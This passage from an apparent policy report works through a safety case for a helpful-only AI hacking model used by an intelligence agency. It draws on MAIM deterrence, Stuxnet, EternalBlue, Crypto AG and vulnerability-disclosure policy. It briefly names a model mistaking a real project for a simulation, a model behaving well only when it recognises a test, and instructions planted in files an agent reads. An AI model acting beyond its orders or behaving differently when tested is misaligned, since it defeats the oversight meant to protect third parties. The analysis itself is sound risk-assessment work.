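| Israel facing a hostile state with a suspected weapons programme | Iraq, Syria, Iran, Libya | 3 of 4 |
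| States that built the bomb after the United States | Nine, from the Soviet Union to North Korea | 0 of 9 bombed beforehand |

The rate ranges from zero to 75%, and there is some logic to each row, but some rows have a built-in bias. Nobody bombed the nine successful programmes before they produced a weapon, but that list excludes any country whose programme was stopped by an attack. Omitting Libya, which gave up its programme in 2003, would change the Israeli row from three attacks in four cases to three in three, and people tend to forget cases in which no attack happened.

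Counting years instead of cases doesn't help much. Four years of monopoly without an attack rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance of attack above about 53%. Even that assumes each year was a separate test, although the same few people were making the decision for the same reasons. The count also depends on what qualifies as an attack. If sabotage such as the Stuxnet worm counted, Iran would have been on the list years earlier.

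Suppose a rival's attack on the data centre that runs an agency's model would do £200 million of harm to third parties, and the risk threshold is £10 million of expected harm a year. Ignoring other risks, the safety case passes only if the chance of an attack is below 5% a year. None of the rows is precise enough to distinguish 4% from 6%. Even zero attacks in nine cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

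A safety case should therefore not rely on a single base rate. Its author will learn more by asking why the decisions differed. The United States did not attack two large countries that could have started a major war, while Israel bombed states that were weaker or busy with another enemy. The decisions also depended on whether the attacker knew where all the targets were and whether the damage would last. An author can answer these questions for a particular rival, then show how the result changes over a wide range of probabilities of attack. If the case passes at 2% and fails at 10%, the author should say so.

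### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors from the technology industry think rivals would sabotage a state's superintelligence project before it was finished. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that had it alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals. If the state lost control of its AI instead, the rivals would be in just as much danger. Hendrycks and his colleagues expect the fear of sabotage to discourage states from racing ahead, and they call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

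They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spying on a developer's messages, staff and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same places.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

The paper argues that a state could not easily protect itself. Data centres above ground are exposed to missiles, and burying one could take three to five times as long as building a normal one. To keep a conflict small, the paper recommends putting data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance on what each step of escalation means, and allowing inspections so that states do not bomb data centres running ordinary chatbots.

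The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) is a play on mutual assured destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate if a rival uses its weapons, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a rival from building advanced AI. Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is therefore a closer precedent than the Cold War stand-off. The United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China, both large countries that could fight back, from building the bomb.

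Supporters of MAIM can fairly reply that hacking a training run is much cheaper and easier to deny than bombing a reactor. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so the victim may not notice the interference. This makes the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder quite plausible. But an attack can't deter anyone if nobody notices it, and a three-week delay would not stop a determined state.

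An agency that uses AI to spy on a foreign AI company may only want to read the company's files, but the victim can't distinguish this spying from the first stage of sabotage on the escalation ladder. The operation could therefore be more likely to escalate than the same break-in at a foreign ministry, even if both use the same tools and do the same direct damage.

### How likely is sabotage?

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the theory into three premises. For simplicity he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is behind:

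- **China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone (about 70%).** AI that does AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one. On the other hand, China's nuclear weapons might still protect it, and many influential people there doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence.
- **If so, China acts, and delays the American project by at least six months (about 60%).** The United States could not make a believable promise to leave China alone once nobody could hold it to that promise. But China might fear escalation, expect to copy or steal the technology soon afterwards, or never see a clear moment to act.
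- **If China does, the United States backs down (about 60%).** Most Americans would rather avoid a world war than dominate China. Hawks might still win the argument, or officials might think that China was bluffing.

Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate that MAIM works as described. The other 75% includes some very different futures:

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
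|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not cause a serious delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

For a safety case, the 17% matters most because it covers the outcomes in which a war is most likely to start. Delaney's figures also imply a 42% chance of serious sabotage, so a reader who looks only at the 25% would greatly underestimate that risk. All of these figures are one researcher's judgements, and the final estimate is sensitive to them. Lowering the probability of each premise by ten percentage points cuts the estimate to 15%, and raising each by ten lifts it to 39%.

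How a rival responds depends a lot on whether it expects AI to improve gradually or suddenly. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that a state that is permanently behind has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI arrive slowly, but much more reason if a small lead could abruptly become decisive.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the weaker state would lose 30 units from retaliation if it attacked, and 10 if it fell gradually behind. It should not attack. Suppose instead that the leader might gain a decisive advantage, and that the weaker state would then lose 100. An attack that is certain to work is worthwhile if the chance of this is above 30%. If the attack works only half the time, the chance has to be above 60%. Making a project harder to sabotage can therefore make an attack less attractive, although Hendrycks and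 colleagues worry that rivals would see heavy fortifications as a sign that a state was about to race ahead.

Recent gains in AI hacking ability have looked more sudden than gradual, as in AISI's Zero Energy tests. Pruet and colleagues call this kind of uneven progress "spiky" and give cyber security as an example. A rival that sees such a jump in hacking might reasonably expect jumps in other capabilities, whether or not they happen.

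### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

The weaker state's fear of being overpowered makes most sense if AI could protect the leading state from nuclear retaliation. According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), an attacker who wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would have to simultaneously prevent it from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, shoot down whatever survived, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of designing and building military equipment enough to make this affordable by the mid-2030s.

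Submarines are probably the hardest part. Pimpale proposes satellites that use radar to look for the wakes of moving submarines and lasers to detect them at depths of up to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, which would fit a century of progress into a decade. Advances in sensing would then overtake the newest American missile submarines before the last of the 12 planned boats went on its first patrol. This is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, but navies have to take it seriously because they order ships decades ahead.

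There are good reasons to doubt that AI would let a country destroy all of a rival's missile submarines. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that physics limits how far the sound of an engine carries through rough water, however clever the listener. The side that is hiding can also use AI, and the Modern War Institute essay suggests underwater drones that imitate missile submarines and fake images slipped into satellite feeds. The attacker would also have to destroy every submarine, because a single survivor might carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. If a country has eight submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all eight is only 66%.

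The main question for missile defence is the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender eventually loses the spending race. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would spend only ten cents for each dollar the attacker spends.

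But that example assumes a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's cost, and Pimpale elsewhere predicts that AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper. A tenfold cut brings the interceptor down to $1 million, which only matches the cost of the missile. The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. If the defender needs three to be reasonably sure of stopping it, or if the missile releases cheap decoys, defence again costs more than attack. So missile defence could become much more practical without making anyone safe enough to start a nuclear war.

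An attacker might instead target the systems that detect an attack and transmit the order to retaliate. The weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, but Goldstein and Salib think the systems that transmit launch orders could be vulnerable. The Modern War Institute essay says the United States has more than 250 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Having so many gives hackers more places to try but makes it hard to disable them all at once. Delaney notes that states can disconnect such systems from outside networks.

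The countermeasures may be more dangerous than the threat. A government that fears losing its leaders could let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone stops it. Russia reportedly still has a partly automatic system from the Soviet era, and North Korea said in 2022 that an attack on its command system would trigger an automatic nuclear strike. Such arrangements make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. A hacking model that entered an early-warning network while searching for something else could make a government fear that its leaders were about to be attacked.

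### Nobody can rehearse a first strike

An attacker could test each part of a disarming strike separately, by tracking its own submarines or shooting down its own missiles, but it could not test the whole plan against the real enemy, which would notice and change its defences. If each of Pimpale's six requirements had an independent 95% chance of being met, the plan would have a 74% chance of success. For a 99% chance of success, each requirement would need about a 99.8% chance of being met. As with the safety devices in a warhead, the parts may not fail independently, since one undetected intelligence error could ruin several.

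AI might produce a more confident prediction, but there would be no way to check it. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that an AI used for defence, to estimate the chance of a surprise attack, has almost no real examples to learn from, and that nobody can measure whether its answers are right. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system to make this estimate, but Soviet intelligence officers fed it bad data because they got credit for filing reports.

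A cautious leader would not attack at these odds, but a rival can't count on that caution and may act long before anyone could carry out a disarming strike. Pimpale expects that states worried about their deterrent would build more weapons, give themselves less time to decide and rely more on launching at the first warning. These changes make accidental war more likely, even if AI never finds any submarines.

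A lead in AI could also be valuable while nuclear deterrence holds. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities to defend it. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with much better AI to win more of these limited conflicts, and perhaps to start more of them. Spying and hacking fall well below the level at which anyone would threaten a nuclear strike, so nuclear deterrence is a weak reason to expect states to hold back from either.

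### Which nuclear comparisons hold

Scholars of AI governance often compare AI to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this comparison. The works cover the early years of the technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

AI resembles nuclear technology in some ways: both have civilian and military uses, matter greatly to the balance of power, and could cause harm on a global scale. The nuclear age also produced concepts for thinking about rivals who fear each other. These are useful even where AI turns out to behave differently, as the contrast between MAIM and mutual assured destruction shows.

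Warnings from the nuclear age also apply fairly well to AI. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan. One of the works that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. A state that is ahead in AI should expect the same suspicion if it proposes rules that would keep every country at its current level. Another work describes how Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project despite strict security. A developer that assumes its country will stay years ahead is also assuming that nobody will steal the model.

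Copying nuclear institutions is much less promising. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to find. Private companies lead the work on AI, whereas governments controlled the bomb from early on, and AI changes faster than a treaty can. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers like the agreement about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Several of the works suggest controlling AI chips instead, since they are physical and come from a few factories. Most of the scholars also reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general technology, not a weapon.

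Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. That is fair, but the review included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. People who think the comparison is useless are less likely to write such works, so the 43 works reviewed probably make it look more helpful than a wider sample would.

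Rivals can detect a nuclear test more easily than an advance in AI, and this difference matters most for escalation. In 1949 the United States and Britain used aircraft to collect radioactive particles on paper filters, and established within weeks that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Air sampling cannot detect that a model has become much better at hacking. Governments can count each other's tanks and aircraft, but Scharre told Rodriguez that it is very hard to know whose algorithms are better without fighting.

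## When covert tools spread, leak or are exposed

Rivals sometimes get hold of each other's tools. Some secret hacking tools have spread beyond their targets, and thieves have published others for anyone to use. Nobody has publicly reported the theft of an agency's hacking model, so a safety case author has little other evidence for estimating what such a model might do to third parties.

### A worm that checked where it was

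The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The control systems there had no internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on a removable drive. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the attackers first infected five organisations with a presence in Iran. The worm then spread through office networks and USB sticks to a computer that engineers used to program industrial controllers. It changed the controllers' code and hid the change. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* links the worm to the removal of about 1,000 centrifuges, because the timing fits an Iranian official's account of the attack.

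The worm also got out through the five organisations' partners. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, roughly 40,000 of them outside Iran. The true number was probably higher, since Symantec could only count machines that could contact the attackers' servers.

The worm did very little harm to most of those computers because it checked for a specific target. It searched each computer for the Siemens software that programs the controllers and, if the software was there, compared the attached equipment with a stored description of the target. It left the controllers unchanged unless the equipment matched. One version required at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set a motor's speed) from either of two manufacturers, running at speeds that few factories use. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three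 computers, and every copy was set to stop spreading in June 2012.

There are no confirmed reports of Stuxnet damaging machinery outside Iran. The main cost to third parties was cleaning infected computers, and there is no reliable total for it. Cleaning 40,000 computers at an assumed £500 each would cost £20 million, twice the £10 million threshold in the earlier examples, even though the checks worked.

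The attackers behind Stuxnet seem to have accepted infections beyond their target. An early version, which Symantec describes in *Stuxnet 0.5*, spread only by infecting project files for Siemens software. Later versions had many more ways to spread, and Symantec thinks the attackers may have considered the extra infections necessary to reach the target.

A reviewer should therefore ask whether the effects of an AI-run operation can spread, and what would stop them. Stuxnet's makers could test its fixed rules on a copy of the target's equipment. A model that decides for itself which machines belong to the target has no such rules to test, and it can misjudge. In the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 treated a real project as part of a simulation. It would be safer for the model to write an attack program with fixed checks that people could test before release. But such a program can't adapt during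 the operation, and the ability to adapt may be why the agency wanted a model.

### A stolen exploit in other hands

EternalBlue was attack code that the NSA used to break into Windows computers through a flaw in how they shared files. The agency reportedly kept the flaw secret for more than five years. On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code along with other NSA tools. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it.

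Other states used the code within weeks:

- **WannaCry** began on 12 May 2017. It encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled some 19,000 appointments, and the government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.
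- **NotPetya** began on 27 June 2017, when attackers hijacked an update to Ukrainian tax software. It wiped computers in Ukraine and then spread through the networks of multinational companies with offices there. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the total at $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence.

The NSA's exploit caused only part of this damage. NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it spread to computers that had the patch, and its makers might have found another way in without EternalBlue. But suppose the leak caused only a tenth of the $14 billion total of the two highest figures, or $1.4 billion. If an agency has a 1% chance each year of losing a tool that does that much harm, the expected harm is $14 million a year, which is about the same as the £10 million threshold.

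If a tool were stolen, the agency's care in choosing targets would not reduce the number of later victims, because the thief would choose the new targets. NotPetya had no checks comparable to those Stuxnet ran on the equipment it reached.

A rival may not need to steal a tool to obtain it. In 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used a version of another NSA tool in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. The company suggested that the group had reconstructed the tool after capturing traffic from an American attack. The same could happen to attack code written by a model, because any target that notices the attack can copy the code.

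### What a thief gets with a model

An exploit stops working on each computer once the owner patches the flaw it uses, but a stolen model can look for another flaw. If the model finds five usable flaws a month, and freely downloadable models need five months to catch up, the thief gets 25 flaws that others could not easily have found, compared with one from a stolen exploit. The model can also write the malware, choose victims and sort the stolen data.

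Someone who steals a helpful-only model doesn't have to train away its refusals, but this usually saves little work. The greater danger is that if the agency fine-tuned the model on its past operations and the unpublished software flaws it knew of, the thief might be able to extract some of those secrets.

Nobody can recall a stolen model or watch how the thief uses it. Open-weight models raise a similar problem. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, a researcher has already used one of them, Kimi K3, to find previously unknown flaws, and no developer could monitor the work. Good open models also limit the harm from a theft, because a stolen model loses its advantage once they match it.

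A large AI model's size makes it harder to steal over a network than an exploit such as EternalBlue, which would fit on any USB stick. Aspen Digital puts one of Alibaba's models at 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up 2.4 terabytes at one byte each. If defenders limit outbound traffic to one megabyte per second, copying the model out takes 28 days. The limit does not stop an insider who can walk out with the disks.

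The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out the most widely used scale for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The scale has five levels. The fourth should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, which involve about 100 people and $10 million. The fifth should stop most of their top-priority operations, which involve about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. RAND judged that no company could reach the fifth level at the time, and that doing so would probably require government help.

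Anthropic's 2025 standard was more modest. It aimed to stop criminals and most insiders, but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, on the reasoning that the models it covered would add little to what such states could already do. This inability argument looks much weaker now that models break into hardened networks. In a December statement with OpenAI, published by Anthropic (2026), the company reported tighter security around its most capable models but did not claim that this security could withstand a determined state.

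The developer's security doesn't protect a copy of its model on an agency's network, and the agencies most likely to hold such a copy have lost secret tools before. An employee took a large set of the CIA's tools, and WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them in 2017. Two known losses by two agencies in the 2010s work out to 10% per agency per year. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 36%, and choosing that decade and those agencies pushes the estimate up. Most leaks also do far less damage than EternalBlue did. A safety case should not use the 10% as a forecast, but a claim in it that the chance of theft is one in a thousand would need strong evidence.

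### Crypto AG and the price of being found out

From 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. It sold many of those countries machines with weakened encryption so that American and German analysts could read their messages. In the 1980s roughly 40% of the foreign government communications that the NSA decoded came from these machines, according to a CIA history that journalists obtained. The BND left in the early 1990s and the CIA sold the company's assets in 2018. The *Washington Post* and two European broadcasters published the full story in February 2020.

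The arrangement was exposed gradually. In 1992, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman who knew nothing about it, and held him for nine months. After he spoke publicly, several countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying. The 2020 reports did more damage. Switzerland had suspended the export licences of a successor company, which dismissed most of its staff that year. Sweden, which relied on the company's equipment, called off a celebration of its diplomatic relations with Switzerland in protest. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry then found that the neutral country's own intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993.

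The comparison with an AI developer is only partly fair. Crypto AG sold its customers rigged machines, whereas a developer with an agency contract helps the agency attack people other than the developer's customers. But foreign customers can't easily verify that the developer's products aren't rigged too. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, relying on a report by TechTimes, describes about six Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos for operations, possibly against China and Iran. A hospital in a country that fears American spying might read that and refuse to let Claude search its software for flaws.

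Lost trust can therefore reduce other people's security as well as the developer's revenue, because people who avoid the developer also go without its defensive tools. That loss of protection could be large. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. Those companies more than doubled the flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese companies without access. A safety case could list the exposure of secret use as a hazard, along with which customers would leave and what protection they would lose.

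### Deciding whether to keep a flaw

If the NSA had told Microsoft about the EternalBlue flaw in its first year, far fewer computers would have been vulnerable in 2017. The United States has a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). It covers "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works:

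1. An agency that finds a flaw reports it to a secretariat and recommends whether to disclose it or keep it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to explain how either choice would affect them.
3. If they can't agree, the review board votes. It includes agencies that hack, such as the NSA and the CIA, and agencies with defensive duties.
4. If the board votes to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. If it votes to keep the flaw, it looks at the decision again each year, or sooner if it learns that someone else is using the flaw.

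Agencies can skip the review for flaws they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. The government wrote the review's rules in 2010, but a former White House adviser told Zero Day that agencies did not properly follow them until after 2013. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links the publication of a revised version to calls for openness after the Shadow Brokers leak.

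The government has said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, provides the only annual figure. It lists 39 disclosures for the 2023 fiscal year, including ten flaws that the board had previously decided to keep. ODNI did not publish how many flaws the government kept that year.

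Keeping a flaw secret is safest when nobody else is likely to find it. A 2017 RAND study found that one set of secret flaws typically stayed secret for about seven years, and that outsiders found roughly 6% of them in a year. Stuxnet suggests that outsiders can find a much larger share, although the four unpatched Microsoft flaws it used are a tiny sample. Unrelated malware had already used one of them in 2008, and a magazine had published details of another in April 2009, more than a year before Microsoft patched it.

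### What happens when flaws arrive in bulk

The VEP dates from a time when finding a serious flaw could take an expert weeks. Mosk reports that the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. If an agency's model found that many in a year, the board would have to decide 40 cases every working day, more than the number of flaws it disclosed in all of 2023.

Even at a constant disclosure rate, the stockpile would grow with the number of flaws found. If 39 disclosures were 90% of the total, the board kept about four flaws. At the same rate, it would keep 1,000 out of 10,000. If outsiders find 6% of the retained flaws each year, as RAND estimated, they would find one of the four about every four years, but about 60 of the 1,000 each year. The real number could well be higher, because rivals using similar models may find the same flaws.

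The government could instead disclose nearly every flaw automatically and have the board review only a few exceptions. Software makers might not be able to keep up. Mosk found that the Glasswing companies fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, although these were some of the richest technology companies in the world. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* notes that only 126 of the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic reported through Glasswing had led to entries in the public catalogue of flaws.

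Mosk found no evidence for another worry, that mass disclosure would help attackers. The number of the companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month did not change. The share exploited fell by about two thirds, but only because disclosures more than doubled. The result is good evidence that disclosing more flaws did not cause more attacks, and weaker evidence that it prevented any.

### The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026

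Two announcements a few days apart tested how the government handles a weakness that software updates cannot quickly fix. News coverage often confused the two.

| | Published lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An Anthropic model | Unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models, separately |
| What became public | Full papers, on 30 November | Only that the weaknesses exist, on 2 December |
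| What they concern | Lattice problems, the mathematics behind new "post-quantum" encryption | Unnamed cryptography already in use |
| Danger today | None to systems in use, according to outside cryptographers | No "immediate and widespread threat", according to US agencies |

Post-quantum encryption is designed to resist future quantum computers. The published results lower long-term confidence in some of its mathematics, but the government still recommends it. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the unpublished weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the new standards.

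Nobody with direct knowledge has publicly said which systems the unpublished weaknesses affect. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses. Several point to elliptic curves, a type of encryption that protects much of the web, and one expert heard from a source that a common curve was "broken". Cryptographers call a system broken if any attack on it works better than it should, even if nobody has the resources to run that attack. That would fit *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which says the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

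It is unclear whether the VEP played any part. The board reviews flaws that come from the government, its contractors or foreign partners, which may not include a company's own research. It usually chooses between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret, and neither suits this case well. A software maker can patch a flaw in days, but replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Publishing the mathematics now would help attackers long before most people could switch, while saying nothing would leave people using weak encryption as spies collect their messages to decrypt later. The government announced that the weaknesses exist but withheld the details. That seems a sensible compromise, although people must trust the NSA's advice without being able to check it. Soghoian notes that many cryptographers regard the agency as a malicious actor.

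He also asks whether the NSA already knew. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. The agency issued a public warning, which VandeHei says came sooner than the companies expected, but it could have done so whether or not it had known for years.

The NSA's next steps matter more for a safety case. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI research on code-breaking at the agency's request. The sources say the NSA is also considering security clearances for such work and a "first look" at important findings. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has disputed the reports of a pause.

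There is a good argument for restricting this research. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' results, and a description of a mathematical attack is far easier to smuggle out than a model. The companies reply that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Two of the companies found weaknesses independently, which supports their reply.

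But a first look at the findings would give a code-breaking agency new ways to read foreign messages without running the developer's model, so restrictions on using the model would not apply. A developer that shares findings on these terms should treat them as a product with its own safety case.

### The tools that stayed secret

Stuxnet, EternalBlue and Crypto AG are famous because they spread, leaked or were exposed. Tools that worked and were retired in secret are missing from the public record, so nobody outside government can calculate how often secret tools harm third parties. Three failures would mean that one in ten programmes went wrong if there were 30 comparable programmes, but only one in a thousand if there were 3,000.

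Stuxnet shows the same bias within a single family of tools. Security companies found the versions that spread widely in 2010. Version 0.5 was older and spread less, and Symantec did not publish its analysis of it until 2013. A researcher who knew only the 2010 versions would have thought that Stuxnet had always spread aggressively.

Some of the missing cases would make secret tools look more dangerous. Crypto AG's customers were losing secrets for decades before they could prove it, and people attacked through a flaw may never learn that a government knew about it and withheld it. An agency's own records would be far better evidence than the public cases. A reviewer with the right clearance could ask how many tools the agency has used, how many it has lost, and how it would know if a rival had copied one.

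## Writing and reviewing the case

Suppose a developer has agreed to give a foreign-intelligence agency a helpful-only version of its best hacking model. The agency will run the model on its own classified network and expects to carry out about 1,000 operations in the first year, mostly to steal documents from foreign governments. The agency is hypothetical, and all the numbers are invented to show how the argument fits together, not to estimate figures for a real agency.

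Ideally, the developer and the agency would write the safety case together. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) recommends this for AI that British security bodies buy from outside suppliers. The developer knows how it trained the model and where it tends to fail, while the agency knows its targets, staff and network. The agency should own the finished case because it will run the operations.

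### The top-level claim

The claim might read:

> Over the next 12 months, the agency's use of this model will cause less than £10 million of expected harm, not counting authorised effects on lawful targets.

"Authorised effects" covers only harm that a separate legal and political review has approved. The first page of the case gives the size of that harm (say, £50 million of expected damage to targets), the minister who approved it and the date the approval lapses. "This model" means one version with one set of tools, so an upgrade needs a new case.

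The calculation is kept simple by counting only serious events and assuming that each would cost third parties £1 billion, well below the highest estimates for WannaCry and NotPetya. A 1% chance of one such event in a year comes to £10 million of expected harm, so the threshold becomes a yearly chance of 1%.

This simplification has two problems. The first is that small accidents add up. If the model damaged the wrong server 50 times a year, at £100,000 each time, the damage would use up half of the £10 million. The example assumes that the agency keeps the total from such accidents negligible. The second is that some of the worst abuses, such as reading an opposition party's email, cost very little money. In the example, any use of the model against domestic politicians or courts therefore counts as a serious event, whatever it costs.

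### Four sub-claims

| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the model for an operation without approval | Two people must start each session, an outside auditor reads the logs, and testers posing as rogue staff fail to run a fake operation | The person abusing the model is senior enough to approve the operation |
| Attack code does not spread beyond the target | Experts inspect the code and release it on isolated copies of ordinary networks | Code that can't copy itself could still reach thousands of firms through a hijacked software update |
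| The model does not exceed its orders | The model attacks when its orders allow it and holds back when they forbid it, and a separate program blocks unapproved addresses | The model behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Nobody steals the model | Testers try to take a copy, both by hacking in and by posing as staff, and an auditor accounts for every copy | Someone has already taken a copy and the agency hasn't noticed |

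The argument also needs a fifth claim, that these four hazards are the only ones that could plausibly cause a serious event. Authors easily forget this kind of claim because it has no tests of its own. The best evidence for it is that people who wanted to find a fifth hazard searched thoroughly and found none.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists seven families of evidence, including experiments, expert judgement, field data and formal methods. Formal methods use mathematics to prove how a program will behave, which nobody can yet do for a large language model. The program that blocks unapproved addresses is simple enough that such a proof might be possible, which is a good reason to rely on it more than on the model behaving well.

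The third sub-claim must hold even under attack, because the target may plant instructions in files that the model reads. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) argues that hacking agents need secure design even when no enemy is present, since they can run arbitrary code and reach sensitive systems. On this view, a test with planted instructions shows roughly the worst the model might do by accident.

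### Adding up the risks

The authors estimate the yearly chance of a serious event from each hazard, then add three precautions one at a time:

| Hazard | At first | Ban self-spreading code | Also secure the site | Also have a person approve each target network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Spread beyond the target | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Model exceeds its orders | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
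| Theft | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **2.5%** | **1.7%** | **1.1%** | **0.8%** |

The agency passes only with all three precautions in place. If it dropped any one of them, the total would go back above 1%.

Adding probabilities is safer here than multiplying them, as designers do for a warhead's safety devices, because adding doesn't require the hazards to be independent. The chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related, so the starting figure is at most 2.5%. It would be 2.48% if the four hazards were independent, and could be as low as 1% if they always occurred together, for instance because one corrupt officer caused them all.

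Each precaution has a drawback. Without self-spreading code, the agency may be unable to reach networks that have no internet connection, which is probably why Stuxnet's makers let their worm spread. Approving networks takes staff time. If each operation involves three networks and an officer spends half an hour checking who owns each one, 1,000 operations take 1,500 hours, or about one person's working year. An agency that allows only 30 seconds per network can't honestly claim the drop from 0.5% to 0.2%.

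The agency may also have to reduce risk further after reaching 0.8%. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to adopt the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. If better locks and staff checks cost £200,000 a year and halved the risk of theft to 0.1%, they would prevent £1 million of expected harm a year, so the agency should pay for them even though it has already passed.

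### How small errors reverse the verdict

The agency passes by 0.2 percentage points. If the true risk from each hazard is a quarter higher than its final estimate, the total is 1% and the claim is false. The same is true if the risk from any one hazard is double its estimate.

Errors of this size are easy to make. The 0.2% for theft might come from a 5% chance that someone steals the model and a 4% chance that the thief then causes a serious event. If the second figure were 10%, the risk from theft would be 0.5% and the total 1.1%. Nobody has the data to tell 4% from 10%, since the public record contains only a few stolen toolkits and no stolen hacking models.

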